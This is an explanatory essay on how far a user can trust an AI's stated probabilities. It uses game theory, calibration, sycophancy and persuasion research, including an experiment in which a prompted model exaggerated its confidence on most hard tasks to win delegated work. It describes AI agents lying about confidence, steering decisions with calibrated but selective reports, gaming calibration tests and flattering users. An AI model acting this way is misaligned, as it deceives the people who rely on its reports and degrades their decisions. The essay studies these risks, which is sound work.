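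A person also has to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof expresses the intended claim, because the computer confirms only that the statement follows from formal assumptions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. A reader who took the Lean check as a guarantee of the written argument would have been deferring without realising it.

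OpenAI also announced in late October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until they release it, nobody else can check the proof, and they can only judge how much to trust OpenAI's announcement.

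## What if the AI may be lying about its probability?

The shop owner wants an AI agent to write a program that keeps track of her stock, and she asks how likely it is to succeed. It says 90 percent. If that is its real estimate, but such programs work only 70 percent of the time, it has made an honest error, like the miscalibrated systems that have no motive to mislead. If its real estimate is 30 percent and it says 90 to get the job, it is lying.

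She can't tell from a single reply whether the AI is lying or mistaken, and sometimes it makes no difference. If 70 percent of the jobs that the AI rates at 90 percent succeed, her credence should be 70 percent either way. The difference matters when the AI's stake in the outcome changes. An honest AI's errors should stay roughly the same, but a dishonest AI may report accurately until it has something to gain, so a record from jobs where it had no stake is weak evidence about jobs where it has one.

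An AI can be dishonest in this sense without planning to deceive, because training may have favoured systems that state high numbers when someone is deciding whether to use them. But it must hold some probability to compare with the one it states, and the usual ways of measuring the probability a model holds don't always agree.

### How far to discount a report

Suppose the AI's true chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.3, and the owner thinks these equally likely. An honest AI states the true figure, while a dishonest one always says 0.9. The owner's credence that the AI is honest, h, is 0.7.

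Imagine 200 such AI systems with one job each. Of the 140 honest ones, 70 have a good chance and say 0.9, and 70 have a poor chance and say 0.3. The 60 dishonest ones all say 0.9, though half of them have a poor chance:

| What the AI says | Chance really 0.9 | Chance really 0.3 | Expected successes | Warranted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 99 of 130 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 21 of 70 | 0.3 |

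For any h, a report of 0.9 warrants a credence of:

(0.9 + 0.3 × (1 − h)) / (2 − h)

Her credence after hearing the report is 0.9 if she is sure the AI is honest, 0.7 if she thinks honesty as likely as not, and 0.6 if she is sure it is dishonest. The last figure is the same as her credence before she asked, since a report she was certain to hear gives her no evidence.

Whether the discount changes her decision depends on the prices. Suppose a working program is worth $100 to her, the AI charges $10 whether or not the program works, and writing it herself always works but takes $50 worth of her time. She should then delegate whenever the probability of success is above 0.6, so 0.76 is enough. If the AI charged $30, the cut-off would be 0.8. She would then delegate if she took the AI at its word, but at 0.76 she should write the program herself.

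If she hears 0.3 instead, she can take the number at face value, because in this example only an honest AI ever says it. She also learns that the AI is honest. In general, a user can take a report closer to face value when it goes against what she suspects the AI wants.

That depends on her being right about what a dishonest AI wants. If it wants to avoid the job, it will always say 0.3. She can then trust a report of 0.9, but on hearing 0.3 her credence should be about 0.44. If she thinks a dishonest AI is equally likely to want the job or to want to avoid it, she should discount both reports a little, moving to 0.81 on hearing 0.9 and to 0.39 on hearing 0.3.

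### Conflicting interests and vague messages

An AI that can state any number has more ways to mislead, but a user who knows its motives can anticipate how it will behave. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender who can say anything and a receiver who then takes an action that affects both. They found that in equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour) the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

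Suppose, for example, that the AI's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely. The owner can hand over any share of a project, and the owner's ideal share equals the chance of success. The AI's ideal share is always 10 percentage points higher. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual share and their ideal.

If the owner believed the AI's number, the AI would add 10 points to it. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, the AI would add 20, so precise numbers can't remain informative. But the AI can still tell her truthfully whether its chance is below or above 30 percent. She hands over 15 percent of the project if it says "below" and 65 percent if it says "above", the midpoints of the two intervals. An AI whose chance is exactly 30 percent would like to get 40 percent of the project, which is equally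 far from 15 and 65. If its chance is lower, it prefers 15 percent, and if its chance is higher, it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

Two intervals are the most it can credibly distinguish when it wants 10 points too many. If it wanted only 2 points too many, there could be five intervals. If it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would be of any use. Crawford and Sobel proved under certain assumptions that the receiver expects to do better the closer the two sides' preferences are, provided that they settle on the most informative equilibrium available. At the extremes, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains, full honesty is possible when the interests are identical, and messages are worthless when they are directly opposed. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself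 stands.)

If an AI's developer earns more when people use the AI, its "80 percent" may mean only "quite likely".

### The Confidence Game

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants and hears from it once. A user who deals with the same AI repeatedly can learn about it, but the AI can also influence what she learns. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a two-round game.

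In each round the AI agent privately learns whether a task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. The user either does the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pays the agent a smaller fee to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. A more able agent finds more tasks easy. The same observation can make the agent seem more honest but less able, or the reverse. For example, if strategic agents always claim high confidence, a report of low confidence shows that the agent is honest but suggests that it isn't very able.

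She learns how well the agent performs only on the tasks she delegates. Her record of its performance therefore has gaps, and the agent can influence where they fall. If it expects to fail at a task, it can protect its reputation by getting her to keep the task.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed every report, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust if the task failed.

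How often the agent bluffs in the first round depends on what it would lose by failing. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always bluffs. For a given opinion of its ability, she is more likely to keep trusting it the more honest she thinks it is, because she more readily blames the failure on bad luck. Suppose instead that a single failure would end her trust, and that a hard task has a 15 percent chance of success. By bluffing, the agent gains this round's fee but has an 85 percent chance of losing the next one. It always bluffs if this round's fee is worth more to it than 0.85 times the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop completely, because if it never bluffed, the user would excuse failures, and it could then bluff without losing her trust.

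Strategic agents can also gain by under-reporting, but only if the user delegates after low reports and not after high ones. An agent with an easy task then says "low" to get the job, while one with a hard task sometimes says "high" so that she won't delegate the task and see the agent fail. Honest agents undermine this pattern because they report every easy task as high. Arghal and colleagues prove that the pattern can persist only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. In their model, then, a user who thinks an agent is at least 50% likely to be honest needn't worry that a low report conceals an easy task.

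### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, play the agent in the first round. They told it its exact chance of success, either 85 or 15 percent, and let it report either number, so any false report was a choice, not a mistake about its own ability. The fee and other payoffs had the same proportions as in the shop owner's $10 example, so the user should delegate when the chance of success was above 60 percent. The researchers varied how honest and able the user thought the agent was and how much the first round counted. They collected nearly 4,000 valid reports across 100 situations.

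The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. It did so on 98 percent of the easy tasks, so nearly all of its false reports were exaggerations. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, the model bluffed about 72 percent of the time. It bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its reputation was, and apparently not because it was reluctant to lie. The researchers also asked it to estimate the payoff from each report, and when the estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95 percent of the time.

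The effect of false reporting on a user depends heavily on the agent's ability. In the experiment, 80 percent of an able agent's tasks are easy, compared with 20 percent of a less able agent's. At the measured rates of false reporting, a user who hears "85 percent" from a strategic agent should have a credence of about 76 percent if the agent is able. If it is less able, her credence should be only 36 percent, and she should do the task herself.

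Arghal and colleagues also calculated that, because of this behaviour, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs would still suffer 71 percent of that loss, because the reports no longer carry the information she would need to avoid it. Similarly, an owner who knows that h is 0.7 can correct 0.9 to 0.76 but can't pick out the 30 bad jobs among the 130.

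These figures come from an artificial set-up in which the prompt told the model that it was strategic and that its report needn't match the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would take on that role unasked. A formula stood in for the user. The model never played a second round, and the calculation of the user's loss assumes that a strategic agent always claims high confidence in that round. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across five versions, the model bluffed on between 56 and 86 percent of hard tasks. The published headline result comes from the version with the least bluffing, and the user's loss was 85 percent under the most manipulative version.

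A second experiment came closer to ordinary use. The same model answered multiple-choice maths questions twice, once when simply asked for an answer and its confidence, and once as a player in the game. Here it had to judge its own chances:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers correct | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
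| Correct when stating 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, and its reports became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the change happened because the model gave worse answers in the game, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Steering with calibrated reports

Insisting on calibration doesn't rule out manipulation, because a perfectly calibrated adviser can still steer a decision. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out, but must by law report the result honestly.

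If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge hears that result, her credence in guilt should be 50 percent, which is just enough for her to convict. So she convicts 60 percent of the defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

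The judge can take each result at face value. She is certain of innocence when she acquits, and half of those she convicts are guilty. Yet she gets 70 of the 100 cases right, no more than if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

An AI can do the same. Suppose it knows which 30 of 100 jobs it would complete, and the owner delegates at 60 percent or more. If it were fully open, it would get those 30 jobs and $300 in fees, and she would be $1,200 better off than if she did all the work herself. If it instead says "60 percent" for the 30 good jobs and for 20 bad ones, and "0 percent" for the rest, it gets 50 jobs and $500. Its reports are calibrated, because 30 of those 50 jobs succeed. But at 60 percent she is indifferent between delegating and doing the work, so she gains nothing at all from the AI. (If she would refuse in a tie, it could leave out one bad job.)

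This AI states probabilities that it doesn't hold, but it could steer the owner just as well without saying anything false. It might run only a crude check, which all 30 good jobs and 20 of the bad ones would pass. Its probability that a passing job is good would then really be 60 percent. The owner should adopt that probability, but she still gains nothing, because the AI chose not to find out which of the passing jobs are bad.

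The prosecutor's method works because he has to stick to his investigation and can't alter the result. An AI normally makes no such commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reports that are official with some probability and are otherwise whatever the sender likes, and a receiver who can't tell which kind she has. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the shop's AI says "60 percent" about every job. Even if it is otherwise completely open, it will say "60 percent" about an average of 21 bad jobs as well as the 30 good ones. Her credence that such a job is good should then be 30/51, or about 59 percent, and she should turn the job down.

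But a calibration test can replace a commitment. According to *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, an expert who knows the true odds can do as well in the long run as one who had promised in advance how to report. In one of its examples, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8, so a truthful forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80 percent after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60 and 40 percent also passes, but one who exaggerates them to 100 and 0 percent fails.

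In practice, a test has to allow some error, and an AI can exploit that too. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) studied how a designer with their own interests would build a predictor that is allowed a fixed amount of calibration error. When the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction, the predictor that is best for the designer overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between. Suppose the owner's test tolerates an average error of 3 points. The AI could then say "60 percent" about 25 bad jobs instead of 20, which would earn it another $50 in fees and leave her $300 worse off than without it. Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show the same pattern of error, so the pattern alone doesn't prove a motive.

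Another test, decision calibration, is weaker than ordinary calibration. It requires predictions to be right on average across the cases in which they lead to the same decision, but not at each stated probability. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows how a sender can choose, from the predictors that pass this test, the one that best serves the sender's interests. An AI that says "60 percent" about the 30 good jobs and 20 bad ones passes this test too.

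### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule penalises false reports that calibration tests miss. The AI that knows which jobs it would complete would get a perfect Brier score of 0 if it said so, but its labels of 60 and 0 percent score 0.12. Scoring therefore puts the AI in the intermediate case that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes, between lying without penalty, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and having to give verifiable information.

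An AI that is scored for accuracy may also gain from the owner's decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that gets one reward for accuracy and another for approval. Suppose the AI loses points equal to 100 times its Brier penalty and gains 4 points whenever it gets a job. If its probability is p and it reports q, it expects to lose 100 × (q − p)² more points than if it had reported p. When the owner delegates at 60 percent or above, an AI whose probability is 45 percent can report 60, which loses it an expected 2.25 points and gains it 4. The AI benefits from exaggerating whenever its probability is between 40 and 60 percent, so the owner will delegate many jobs that she should have kept.

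Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to let the AI exaggerate but raise the threshold for delegating. If she delegates only at 80 percent or more, an AI whose actual probability is 60 percent would gain 4 points by claiming 80 and lose the same number. Below 60 percent, an AI would lose more than it gains by claiming 80, and above 60 it would gain more than it loses. She therefore delegates exactly the jobs she would choose if she could see the AI's actual probability. She shouldn't adopt its reported probabilities as her own, though, because an AI that reports 80 percent may actually hold anything from 60 to 80.

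To set the bar, the owner must know how much the AI values a job compared with accuracy. If a job is worth more than 16 points to the AI, no bar is high enough, because an AI that believes its chance of success is 60 percent loses only 16 points by claiming certainty. Someone also has to see how the jobs turn out, and an owner who rejects every low report never learns whether those reports were accurate. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Chen and colleagues with working out which decision rules keep reports truthful when the reports guide the decision. These rules must give every option some chance of being chosen, so the owner would occasionally have to let the AI attempt a job it had called hopeless.

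Users can rarely impose such rewards. In the Confidence Game, the user cannot score the agent and can penalize it only by no longer delegating to it. Developers can reward accuracy during training, as Damani and colleagues did with the Brier score, but a system that also learns to win approval will trade accuracy off against approval.

### Comparing the report with what the AI holds

A more direct check would be to compare the stated probability with the model's internal state. A probe reading of 30 percent alongside a stated probability of 90 percent would be a reason for suspicion. But such gaps can arise without dishonesty, since the probe in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* left most of the variation in stated confidence unexplained.

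The maths experiment suggests an easier comparison, which is to ask the same question with and without something at stake. When the model reported confidence below 60 percent with nothing at stake, it claimed 60 percent or more in the game about 65 percent of the time. The owner could describe the stock program in a fresh conversation and ask how likely an AI agent would be to write it correctly, without mentioning that she is about to hire one. If the answer is much lower than when she offers the job, she should give the higher one less weight. This won't help if the AI guesses why she is asking, or if it exaggerates equally in both conversations. She should also repeat the comparison over several jobs, since a model's answers vary even when nothing is at stake.

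### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An early version included "Express uncertainty" in a list of default behaviours, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. This is a weaker requirement than honesty about a probability, because a model can meet it by adding "but I can't be sure" to a number 60 points higher than its actual estimate.

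A published rule is evidence of what the developer wants, but the owner needs to know what the model does. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which also covers honesty and factuality. The most informative tests for the owner would be ones in which the model gains something by overstating its chances. If good results on such tests raised her credence in the AI's honesty from 0.7 to 0.9, its report of 90 percent would warrant a credence of about 85 percent instead of 76.

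## What if talking to the AI changes the user's judgement or the outcome?

An AI can report its probability honestly and still mislead the shop owner, because the conversation may distort her judgment. Her response to the number can also change the outcome. Either effect would violate the condition that the report influences her only as evidence and doesn't alter the event.

### Expecting to be persuaded

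Suppose the owner is 50 percent confident that a second shop would make a profit. She plans to discuss it with an AI tonight and is sure she will be 80 percent confident afterwards. The reflection principle requires her to be 80 percent confident already. If that seems absurd to her, she doesn't regard the conversation as good evidence.

There is no third option, because she can't expect evidence to raise her credence on average.

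Sometimes she should change her confidence before talking to the AI. If she is sure that it will show her good sales figures from similar shops, she already has reason to think that such shops do well. To check whether this applies to her, she could imagine asking the AI to argue against the second shop. If she would leave that conversation 20 percent confident, she can't treat both predictions as evidence, since she can't be both 80 and 20 percent confident now.

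### The drug, the dinner and the Sirens

The best-known counterexamples to reflection involve later selves who are worse judges or have less information. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take it tomorrow, reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident today. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti, but you will later forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti for 10 percent of your dinners. Reflection requires you to be 10 percent confident now that you are eating spaghetti, even though you can see it.

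A long conversation with an AI could make the owner overconfident, or make her forget a doubt she had good reason to hold.

Ulysses knew the Sirens' song would convince him to steer towards them. He wanted to hear it anyway, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. Van Fraassen named his 1995 paper on reflection after the story. Ulysses didn't treat the conviction he expected to have as evidence, and he made sure he couldn't act on it. The owner could do something similar by promising her accountant, before she talks to the AI, that she won't sign a lease for a week.

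### Correcting for distortion

Briggs's formula, x − D, covers these cases. Here x is your own later credence, and D is how far you expect it to exceed what your evidence will support. If nothing you could learn by tomorrow would justify 99 percent confidence that you can fly, D is 0.99 minus your present credence, so the formula leaves your credence unchanged.

Briggs points out that the drug could make you overreact to the evidence you have, or make you believe false evidence, such as that God has told you that you can fly. An AI could likewise mislead the owner with eloquence or with invented facts.

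Usually the distortion is only partial. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90 percent certain that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 percent chance that he guessed wrongly. D is therefore 0.05, and your current credence in heads, given that he will convince you of it, should be 95 percent. His eloquence is a reason to discount what he says slightly, but not to ignore it.

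For the owner, suppose the AI may or may not have useful data about shops like hers. This is what she expects from 100 such conversations:

| What the AI has | Conversations | Credence she leaves with | Credence her evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data that favour the shop | 30 | 80% | 80% |
| Good data against the shop | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| No useful data, but it argues for the shop anyway | 40 | 80% | 50% |

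She leaves 80 percent confident in 70 of the conversations, and in 40 of those she is 30 points too high. D is therefore 40 × 0.3 / 70, or about 0.17. Given that she will leave 80 percent confident, her credence now should be about 63 percent.

Before the conversation, she expects her later credence to average 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is 12 points above her present 50 percent. A 40 percent chance of being 30 points too high also gives an average distortion of 12 points. The gap always equals the average distortion because properly weighed evidence doesn't change the average credence she expects.

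She can plan to move to 63 percent afterwards, but a persuasive AI may also convince her that this was one of the conversations with good data, so she should write the correction down beforehand. If she can reliably tell the two kinds of conversation apart, she can do better by staying at 80 percent after those with good data and returning to 50 percent after the others. In a variant of the magician example, the cue is that Persi speaks faster when he is guessing.

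### Which self should she trust?

Defenders of reflection reply that the principle still applies if you regard your later self as better informed and its judgement as undistorted. For example, Elga's treatment of Joe's forgotten sushi also applies to Talbott's dinner.

A conversation can both improve and impair the owner's judgement. Suppose the AI flatters her into overconfidence and then teaches her something true about local rents. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn proposes treating this as two changes, one for the worse and one for the better. She should trust the opinion she would have formed if she had learned about the rents without the flattery, rather than her earlier or later opinion. He doesn't offer a general method for working out what that opinion would be.

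A conversation that changes what the user counts as good evidence is even harder to judge. Briggs imagines an agnostic who may enrol at a university where all the professors think belief can be a matter of choice. She expects that studying there would make her 90 percent confident that God exists. She should defer to her later self if she thinks the university would teach her to notice real evidence, but not if she thinks it would ruin her standards. A user who expects an AI to convince her that she is too cautious has to make the same judgement about the AI, and she can't use the reflection principle to make it.

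### How far can an AI move people?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

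| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage disappeared. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

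These experiments measured how far people's views moved, but not whether they moved closer to the truth. Agreement with a policy depends partly on values, so a 13-point shift in agreement isn't the same as a 13-point change in a credence. The researchers did check the persuaders' factual claims with an automated system. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

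So the owner can't assume she would notice a distortion as it happened. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and people who ask an ordinary question may get a more balanced answer.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may have recovered from a distortion, as in Christensen's drug example, or forgotten good arguments, as one forgets a meal in Talbott's dinner example. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that the original shift was unjustified.

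### Counting your own opinion twice

An AI may also distort the owner's judgment by agreeing with her. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user appears to believe or want. An AI should sometimes shift towards the user's view, because she may have information that it lacks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as shifting further towards the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies.

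*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt 2026) measured how far 18 AI models shift their stated credence in a claim to match the user's. The researchers wrote prompts that suggested different degrees of belief in each of 349 claims but contained no new evidence. Other AI models estimated the credence expressed in each prompt and reply. A score of 20 means that the log odds expressed in the replies moved about a fifth as far as those in the prompts. In conversation, the leading models of August 2026 scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). The same models scored between 17 and 70 when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, even though the researchers counted only tasks where the claim's truth clearly mattered.

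This makes it easy for the owner to count her own opinion twice. Suppose an AI with a score of 28 would give the second shop a 50 percent chance of making a profit if she asked neutrally. Instead, she tells it she is 80 percent confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI's odds rise from even to 4^0.28, or about 1.5 to 1, so it states about 60 percent.

If she takes this as independent support, she will multiply her odds by 1.5 and move to about 86 percent. If she keeps telling the AI her new credence and updating the same way, her log odds will grow by 28 percent each round. After five rounds she will be more than 99 percent confident, although she has learned nothing about the shop.

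The example assumes that the score applies to stated percentages, whereas Botas and colleagues measured ordinary prose. Their scores also depended on which AI had written the prompts. But she could make this mistake even with an AI that isn't sycophantic. If it reasonably raised its probability because her confidence suggested that she knew something, that probability would still partly reflect her opinion. She can avoid the problem by asking the AI before she gives her own opinion.

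The repetition may be less obvious in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots often rephrased and extended something the user said, then affirmed it and told the user it had grand implications.

### Can sycophancy mislead an ideal reasoner?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Each user starts undecided on a question with one true and one false answer, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices one of the two answers, with a probability equal to her credence in it. The chatbot receives two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best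 supports the answer she just voiced, even if it has to make it up.

The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 in one direction or the other. If she receives twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, she will be over 99 percent confident of the falsehood. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became this confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 percent of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

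Making the chatbot report only true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Each of the two facts has a 40 percent chance of supporting the falsehood, so an impartial chatbot would give the user a supporting fact 40 percent of the time. If she voices the falsehood, a chatbot that picks facts to agree with her can give her a supporting one whenever at least one exists, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 percent. She treats the selected fact as a random one, so true reports can push her further from the truth.

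These users update ideally but are wrong about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew how the chatbot might behave and estimated its sycophancy during the conversation. They were misled much less often. Sycophancy still affected them when it occurred in 10 to 50 percent of replies, but at higher rates they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot.

Probability theory limits how often such informed users can be badly misled. They expect only 1 percent of the claims they are 99 percent confident of to be false. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible, they can therefore become 99 percent confident of the falsehood in only about 1 percent of conversations. That could still be a lot of people if hundreds of millions use chatbots, but the very high rates in the simulations depend on users wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

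A user can't always detect sycophancy by looking for a foreseeable shift. Suppose the owner thinks roadworks and high prices are equally likely to be the main reason for a fall in her sales. The AI will support whichever she mentions, and she will leave 90 percent confident of it. Her expected credence in roadworks is still 50 percent, because she is as likely to end up at 10 percent as at 90. But neither credence is justified, since D is 0.4 in one case and −0.4 in the other. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove more generally that if an AI generates examples that fit whatever hypothesis a user states, the users' average credence doesn't change, but each of them becomes more certain.

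They tested the idea with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it three times, and an AI gave them a new sequence after each of the first two guesses. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without special instructions, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5 points. When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it, and confidence fell by 57 points.

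The task was abstract, with little at stake, and more people dropped out of the group with random sequences. But the result suggests that an AI can keep people from discovering a mistake by giving them only examples that fit their guess. The owner could instead ask it for the strongest evidence against her view.

### Predictions that change what happens

Reporting a probability can also affect the event it is about. Suppose all the depositors at a small bank read the same AI's probability that the bank will fail this week. If the probability is below 50 percent, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the probability is 50 percent or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 98 percent.

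The bank's chance of failing is 10 percent if the AI states 10 percent, and 98 percent if it states 98. A depositor should match either number, and an AI that always stated the same one for banks like this would be perfectly calibrated. But the AI's choice between them determines how likely the bank is to fail. After reading "98 percent", a depositor is right to expect failure and withdraw her money, even though the bank would probably have survived if the AI had stated 10. If the AI states 30 percent, she shouldn't match it, because the chance is then 10 percent.

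Rewarding the AI for accuracy could make things worse. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it states 10 percent and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 if it states 98 percent, so it would score better by stating 98 percent and starting a run.

With other kinds of influence, the Brier score can even reward a false report. Suppose the depositors of another bank react gradually, so that its chance of failing is 20 percent plus half of whatever probability the AI states. The only accurate forecast is then 40 percent. But if the AI states q, its expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest when q is zero. An AI trying to minimize its penalty would therefore state that failure is impossible, and the bank would fail 20 percent of the time. The proof that the Brier score encourages honesty doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event.

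In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the reports with the best expected scores are generally inaccurate when predictions influence outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, they show that special scoring rules can bring the report with the best expected score as close as desired to a probability that is accurate once it is reported, if the influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

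Developers may also create such predictors unintentionally, by retraining an AI on the outcomes of its earlier predictions. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call a predictor stable if no other would be more accurate on the outcomes that its own use produces. They show that repeated retraining leads to a stable predictor under certain conditions, one of which is that outcomes don't respond too strongly to predictions. But a stable predictor isn't necessarily good for the people it affects. In the first bank, for example, predictions of 10 and 98 percent are both stable.

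Other predictions are self-defeating. Suppose a regulator rescues a third bank whenever the AI states a chance of failure of 50 percent or more. The rescue cuts the chance of failure to 5 percent, and without it the chance is 95 percent. Any probability the AI states will be wrong, so depositors should never adopt it as their own. Depositors who know about the regulator can still recalibrate. They should be 95 percent confident of failure when the AI states 30 percent, and 5 percent confident when it states 80 percent.

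The owner's own decisions can have similar effects. If the AI gives her second shop a 30 percent chance of success, she may open it but spend little on staff and advertising, which makes failure more likely. She should instead ask for the chance of success if she spends $20,000 on it and the chance if she spends $5,000. She can then choose between the plans without making either number wrong.

Separate probabilities would help the first bank's depositors less. The AI could correctly state a 10 percent chance of failure without a run and a 98 percent chance with one, but each depositor would still have to guess what the others would do.

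## What if two AIs, or an AI and a human expert, disagree?

The shop owner may have good reason to match either of two advisers when she has heard only that one, and still not know what to think once she has heard both. Matching determines what her credence should be given either adviser's number alone, but not what it should be given both numbers, even if they are the same.

Suppose that of 80 shipments, 30 travel by air, 30 by rail and 20 by truck. Air and rail shipments always arrive on time, and truck shipments do so half the time. One AI can recognise only rail shipments. It gives them a 100 percent probability of arriving on time and gives all others 80 percent, because 40 of the other 50 arrive on time. A second AI can recognise only air shipments, and likewise gives the rest 80 percent. If a shipment's owner knows only one AI's probability, she should adopt it. But if both AIs give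 80 percent, the shipment must be on a truck, and her credence should be 50 percent.

The numbers in this example come from *How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis 2024). In another of the paper's examples, two experts each give a moderate probability to something that their combined evidence makes certain. Say a parcel is equally likely to be in any of six vans. One AI has narrowed it down to vans 3 and 4, so it gives van 3 a probability of a half. The other has narrowed it down to vans 1, 2 and 3, so it gives van 3 a third. Anyone who knows what both AIs have ruled out can be sure that the parcel is in van 3.

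### Gallow's theorem

When two advisers disagree, it is tempting to split the difference, perhaps giving more weight to the one with the better record. Dmitri Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018), proved that this conflicts with matching. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability, these four things can't all be true:

1. She isn't certain that the two experts will give the same number.
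2. Given only the first expert's number, she matches it.
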